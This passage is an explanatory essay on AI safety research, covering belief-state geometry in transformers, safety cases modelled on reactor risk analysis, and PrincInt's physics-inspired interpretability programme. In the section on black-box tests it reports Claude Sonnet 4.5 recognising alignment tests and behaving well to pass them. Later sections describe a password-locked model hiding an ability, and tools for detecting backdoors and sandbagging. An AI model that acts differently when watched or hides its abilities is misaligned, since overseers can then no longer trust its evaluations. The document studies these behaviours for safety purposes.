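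The formula also led to a prediction that could easily have failed. When x is above 1/3, the machine tends to leave its state, and 1 − 3x is negative. A token should then count for a state or against it depending on whether it came an even or odd number of steps ago. An attention head can't assign negative weights, so one head should not be enough. The researchers found that a transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry, and adding a second head fixed it. This is progress towards finding the missing circuit, though only for Mess3 and single-layer networks. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe the bending step. Their formula fitted closely when the machine emitted its state's own token between 20 and 60 percent of the time, and gradually less well outside that range.

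The geometry also occurs outside transformers. Keenan Pepper, another hackathon participant, found it in recurrent neural networks, an older design that does read tokens one at a time. The 2024 paper predicted it in a newer design called Mamba too, but did not test this.

### Fitting larger worlds into the network

Simplex proposes that a network can solve the compression problem by dividing the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and gave the transformer a single token for each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the data marked the five processes as separate. Each process had a three-dimensional state, so tracking every joint possibility takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all.

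The transformers settled on about ten dimensions, with each process in its own independent set of directions. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some information, the networks still separated them at first and only later used more dimensions. Separate tracking takes far fewer dimensions, but it depends on the data dividing neatly into parts, and nobody knows how far natural language does. As in Mess3, each process's belief states also corresponded exactly to its next-token probabilities, so this experiment gives no further evidence about whether transformers track the future beyond the next token.

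Parts of the real world also affect one another. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, including the early PIBBSS affiliate Fernando Rosas, trained transformers on the joint output of simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. The transformers again kept a separate belief about each agent, which a linear regression recovered almost perfectly.

This group also tested whether the network uses the beliefs. They replaced its belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence of tokens would have produced. The network's prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to the prediction Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. The method did not work well for every process they tried, but it gives direct evidence that the network uses the beliefs, which the 2024 paper lacked.

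### Real language models

All of these networks trained only on the artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Shai and Riechers, looked for belief states in six ordinary open language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. For each of 40 hidden Markov models, they gave every language model a prompt of 20,000 letters, all F, Q or V, that the hidden Markov model had generated. Thirty of the hidden Markov models were newly designed, so that they were unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

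The models learned to predict the letters from the prompt alone. A linear regression on their activations recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, but scored very low on shuffled and random beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than next-token probabilities could account for. Replacing the belief in one of the later layers shifted the model's prediction to fit the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

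This is a big step up from a four-layer network, but the researchers deliberately chose processes that the models could predict well. The best-studied model still typically predicted no better than a simple method that looks back only three to five letters, so it may not make full use of the beliefs that a regression can find in it. Changing a belief also changes the next-token odds it implies, and the edits may work only through those odds. Balcells and colleagues tried edits that left those odds unchanged, and these changed later layers. They could not establish whether the information in a belief beyond the next-token odds affects predictions further ahead, which is the part of the theory that the Zero-One-Random example was meant to illustrate.

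Strings of F, Q and V are also very different from ordinary writing. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process inside readable prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, ordered in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 5 percent chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text.

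The regression recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of only 0.49. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from identifying the current direction from the recent words, and only about 0.08 from having learned how the directions follow one another. Jerpelea considers this a confirmation of the 2024 result in a more realistic setting, though the 0.08 difference is small.

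A further test gave clearer evidence that the network had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions and checked how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best in this network but ranked somewhere in the middle in the comparison networks.

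## Basic research aimed at safety guarantees

Teixeira's case for early experiments doesn't settle what the theories are for. He answers this most fully in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (2024), a LessWrong post written with colleagues including Lauren Greenspan. They argue that basic scientists who want to help with AI safety should aim for the knowledge needed to guarantee that an AI system is safe.

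### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Teixeira and his colleagues took this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, and their main example is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires engineers to show that a new reactor design has a theoretical core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year.

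Nobody could establish this by running reactors and counting the accidents. Engineers instead list the ways an accident could start, follow each one through the systems that might stop it, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every ten years, its emergency generators fail one time in a hundred, and its last backup for cooling also fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of core damage by this route is

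0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or 1 in 100,000. The engineers add up all the routes and estimate how wrong the total might be. The commission's guide tells them which methods and assumptions are acceptable.

They can do this only because reactor physics and engineering are mature. For instance, multiplying the two backups' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, so someone has to know the plant well enough to notice that a single flood could disable both.

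Teixeira and his co-authors liken assessing the risk of AI to estimating a reactor's risk without nuclear physics, because AI has no comparable science. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had already proposed some general forms of argument that an AI system is safe, such as that it is unable to do serious harm, that people can control it, or that it is trustworthy. But a developer who uses one of these arguments still needs well-founded assumptions about how the system works. Teixeira and his co-authors call robust safety cases for advanced, high-risk AI "hypothetical objects".

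### What black-box tests can show

Without a mature science, developers mostly rely on tests. In a black-box evaluation, testers give a model tasks and look only at its behaviour. If the model fails them all, its developer can make an inability argument, for example that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. The weak point of this argument is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Someone may later find a better prompt that lets the same model succeed.

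In a LessWrong comment, Teixeira argued that evaluation designers have no hope of knowing that a model is definitely incapable of something, no matter what elicitation techniques people invent later. He thinks this would take an understanding that is "Science-of-AI-complete", meaning about as hard to reach as a complete science of AI.

Teixeira does think better tests are worth having. He expects more realistic tests in critical areas, a library of the best prompting and training recipes, and better forecasts of how much people can improve a model after its main training. Experts could then say that the probability of a model being able to cause a given catastrophe seems acceptably low. But they would have "vibed out" this probability, as he put it, so it would be a judgement and not a guarantee. He said he doesn't work on evaluations, and guessed that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research,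 a group that tests AI models for deception, had stronger hopes for formal statistical guarantees.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later case that supports Teixeira's caution. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by changing the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Teixeira was writing about what a model can do, whereas this case is about what it tends to do, but good test results can mislead about both.

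### Safety cases in 2026

By the start of 2026, most safety cases for AI were still sketches, covering risks such as misuse, cyberattacks and models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have committed to making safety cases once their models reach certain risk thresholds, and Anthropic has published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have proposed that developers use safety cases to carry out their own safety policies. The institute's alignment team uses them to organise research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team divides a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel. Teixeira and his co-authors had proposed a similar approach.

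Clymer disagrees with them about the main obstacle. He thinks companies could build comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them takes more work than it is worth. He doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, but he thinks developers might become more than 90 percent confident after a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they trust, have it build and check a more capable one, and repeat the process. This could get around the missing science, because nobody would need to understand the last system directly. But 90 percent confidence leaves a 10 percent chance of being wrong, which is a thousand times the yearly limit for core damage.

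Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects to the safety case format. He worries that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason badly, and he would rather see companies report the risks they find. His objection is reasonable, but it applies less to the research that Teixeira and his co-authors want, because a better understanding of the model would also improve an honest risk report.

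### Basic research with a use in mind

They recommend use-inspired basic research, a term from Donald Stokes's 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. Stokes objected to placing research on a single line from pure to applied, because a project can seek fundamental understanding and practical benefit at the same time. Louis Pasteur, for example, wanted both to understand how microorganisms live and to solve public health problems.

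Teixeira and his co-authors also cite James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory of electromagnetism they trace to the need for better transmission cables. This example is weaker because it is hard to say how much the cables mattered. Maxwell worked on electrical standards for the telegraph, but he also wanted to put Faraday's lines of force into mathematical form.

They claim that a clear purpose makes basic research more likely to benefit society and, more strongly, that a well-chosen purpose also improves the research itself. For instance, a safety case that has to hold in many settings requires a general theory. One that has to cover rare disasters pushes researchers to look for dangers nobody has thought of, and one that has to show how much its conclusion depends on each assumption requires them to state those assumptions. The stronger claim is plausible but untested. They also left the details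 of the safety cases for later work, so in 2024 they could offer scientists a general purpose but no list of problems.

### Trading with a safety case

Basic scientists and safety engineers have different standards and vocabularies, so they may struggle to work together even when they want to. Teixeira and his co-authors look for a solution in the history of science. The historian Peter Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups from different scientific cultures exchange ideas without merging. A "boundary object" is something that all the groups work with but each understands differently.

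Their main example is the development of radio transmitters during the Second World War. Theoretical physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics. Radio engineers saw a design problem, in which a certain input had to produce a certain output, and governments saw equipment they needed to win the war. The physicists' theory helped the engineers design microwave circuits. The physicists picked up some of the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs, and this way of thinking later influenced quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and matter.

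In AI safety, the boundary object would be a safety case:

- **Basic scientists** would get a purpose and a source of questions. If a safety case rests on an assumption nobody can justify, that gap is a research problem.
- **Applied scientists** would build the safety case from tests and other evidence, such as a model's activations or saved versions from different stages of training. They would depend on basic research to check their assumptions and estimate their uncertainty.
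- **Policymakers** would get standards they could write into law, and regulators would need to understand the argument well enough to judge whether a company had met them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, gave little idea of what counted as a "hazardous capability".

Teixeira and his co-authors admit that their use of trading zones is unorthodox, since scholars normally use the idea to describe past collaborations rather than to plan new ones. In the radio example, the war also gave everyone an urgent reason to cooperate, which AI safety may lack. The example shows that such exchanges can be productive, but not that someone can create one by choosing the right boundary object.

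Some fields are also better placed to trade than others. Teixeira and his co-authors sort basic research by whether it is oriented to safety and whether it is legible, meaning that applied scientists can easily see its relevance. Much of interpretability is both. Agent foundations is oriented to safety but not legible, so it needs people to translate and summarise it for outsiders. Parts of physics and neuroscience are neither, as was computational mechanics before outsiders helped show its relevance to interpretability. For these fields, they recommend scouting for researchers and supporting them directly, which is much of what PIBBSS does. A newcomer who poorly understands the risks might otherwise help make AI more capable without making it safer. They don't discuss research that is legible but not oriented to safety, which presumably includes much ordinary machine learning.

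One reader noted that the radio example involved nation-states working towards a wartime goal, and asked whether safe advanced AI might also need "big science", meaning very large collaborations. Teixeira replied that he didn't know the term, but was much more optimistic about futures with large-scale coordination among expert communities. He was still working out how governments, companies and universities should relate to one another.

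Greenspan gave a longer answer in *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* (2025). She distinguished projects that governments direct towards a narrow goal, such as the Manhattan Project, from those that scientists start because they need to share resources, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN. She preferred the CERN model, because a government might choose the wrong goal and discover this too late. But she thought a government-led project was more likely, and suggested starting with many small collaborations and building up to something like CERN.

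### PIAMI and the case for statistical physics

PrincInt is now trying to supply some of the missing science through Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI). In his keynote at the April 2026 workshop, Teixeira presented PIAMI as a possible source of high-confidence statistical guarantees, which would support a robust understanding of what AI systems can do and how they fail as they grow.

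PrincInt chose statistical physics because it deals with systems that have too many parts to follow individually. Physicists can calculate the air pressure in a room from a few overall quantities, without tracking every molecule. A neural network also has a vast number of interacting parts. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs can produce quite different weights. Anyone interpreting a network has to decide which parts of its structure are meaningful and which are accidents of that run. Mean-field theory, a tool from physics, simplifies the mathematics by replacing the many separate influences on each part with their average effect.

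People outside PrincInt share this hope. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) expects the physics of complex systems to help explain how large neural networks learn and compute. But unlike the molecules of a pure gas, the parts of a network are not interchangeable, because training gives them different functions, and a rare detail may matter more for safety than the average. PrincInt partly allows for this by assuming that important structure can appear at several scales. It is also developing a mean-field model that keeps more detail about a network's inner layers.

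### PIRAMID's three teams

PIRAMID, PIAMI's internal research division, has separate teams for learning theory, interpretability tools and synthetic data. The theorists predict what structure a network will learn, the tool builders try to find it, and the synthetic data lets both groups check their answers. The results below are these teams' work, not Teixeira's own.

**Learning theory.** Dmitry Vaintrob's team has studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, and worked out how similarities between training and test examples affect which related examples the network gets right or wrong together. Most theories of generalisation predict only the average error, but a model with a good average could still fail on a whole cluster of similar cases. The team's result was unpublished when PrincInt described it. In July 2026, the team set a target of producing a full case study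 within a few months. The study would use a statistic from theory to predict how a realistic model generalises or gains an ability.

Causal Perturbative Elicitation, an interpretability method from Andrew Mack's team, searches for small changes to a model's weights that have large effects on its behaviour, without requiring the behaviour to be specified in advance. The team tested it on a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Using fewer than 64 prompts, the method recovered 85 percent of the hidden performance.

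This result is relevant to Teixeira's comment about evaluations, because an ordinary black-box test without the password could have missed the ability. But it doesn't provide the guarantee he thought was out of reach. The method can confirm that a model has a hidden ability, but it may also miss one. People had also locked this ability themselves, and one that a model hid on its own might be harder to recover.

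Mack's team is also designing transformers that are easier to interpret because they are sparse, meaning that they use only a few of their connections or features at a time. Earlier work estimated that training a transformer with sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary one that performs equally well. The team has so far made only the activations sparse. It wants to make the weights sparser too within six months, while keeping the training compute below about ten times that of an ordinary transformer.

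**Synthetic data.** Ari Brill's team uses percolation, a theory of how random links join points into clusters, to create data whose hidden structure is known in advance. At a critical density of links, the clusters come in all sizes and have a fractal shape. The team repeatedly divides each cluster into smaller parts and gives each part a hidden variable. Together, these variables determine the answer a neural network has to learn.

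When the team trained a network on this data, a linear regression recovered the hidden variables better from the network's activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for variables covering larger parts of a cluster, perhaps because broad structure is easier to see in the raw input. As with the first belief-state experiment, this doesn't show that the network uses what the regression finds, and the team plans to test that next. The team wants to release a public benchmark for interpretability tools within a year. The benchmark will be most useful if real data has a similar hierarchy, which the team lists as an open question.

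### The dispute over ambitious interpretability

A reviewer could not yet use any of these results to calculate a probability of failure, the way engineers do for a reactor. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that interpretability will ever provide robust guarantees, for example that a model isn't deceptive, because he thinks models are too complex and messy.

His team's doubts come partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a lower error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The Sonnet 4.5 repair also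 used a much simpler tool, a single direction in the activations that Anthropic's researchers had calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Nanda and colleagues compare basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". They advise researchers to explore for a fixed period and then look for a task on which their idea makes a difference. Their own team aims for two weeks, an ambitious target, but they say the best length varies. They also expect a stronger justification for work on toy models, because its findings may be quirks that don't carry over to large models. This is a problem for PIRAMID, whose theory and data teams depend on toy models. Nanda and colleagues still think some of the field should pursue ambitious work, and they would welcome a complicated method from theory if it worked on an important task.

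One commenter objected that nobody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Teixeira and his co-authors want basic research to have a practical purpose, but they are happy for scientists to follow their curiosity away from that purpose and don't expect quick results.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher, speaking personally, defends the larger goal by comparing it to a programmer's debugger. A debugger shows what a program is doing, so the programmer doesn't have to guess at a fault from scattered clues. Similarly, people who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. The researcher admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, but sees this as a reason to keep improving.

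A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible, because an AI system contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if researchers settle for partial understanding.

In its announcement of PIRAMID, PrincInt says that fully reverse engineering an AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment methods that keep working as AI grows. It treats full reverse engineering as a useful proxy for faithful explanations, which track the mechanism a model actually uses. It doesn't explain "neither necessary nor sufficient" further, but both parts make sense. A safety case might need only a few reliable statements about a model, and someone could understand a dangerous system completely without knowing how to make it safe.

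This makes PIRAMID's approach closer to Google DeepMind's than the word "ambitious" suggests. The tools team will also measure its progress on practical tasks, such as detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But Nanda's team would be glad to use a tool that works even if nobody knows why, while PrincInt thinks an analysis that can't account for randomness is unlikely to be faithful, however well it scores.

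For a safety case, PrincInt has the better argument, since a reviewer needs some reason to believe that the tool will also work on the next model. But the theory has to be ready in time. Nanda and colleagues think AI that can match people at most tasks may be two to five years away, and they particularly value work that would be useful in that period. PIRAMID's published targets cover the next six to twelve months, but they are for better theories, benchmarks and tools, not a finished safety case.
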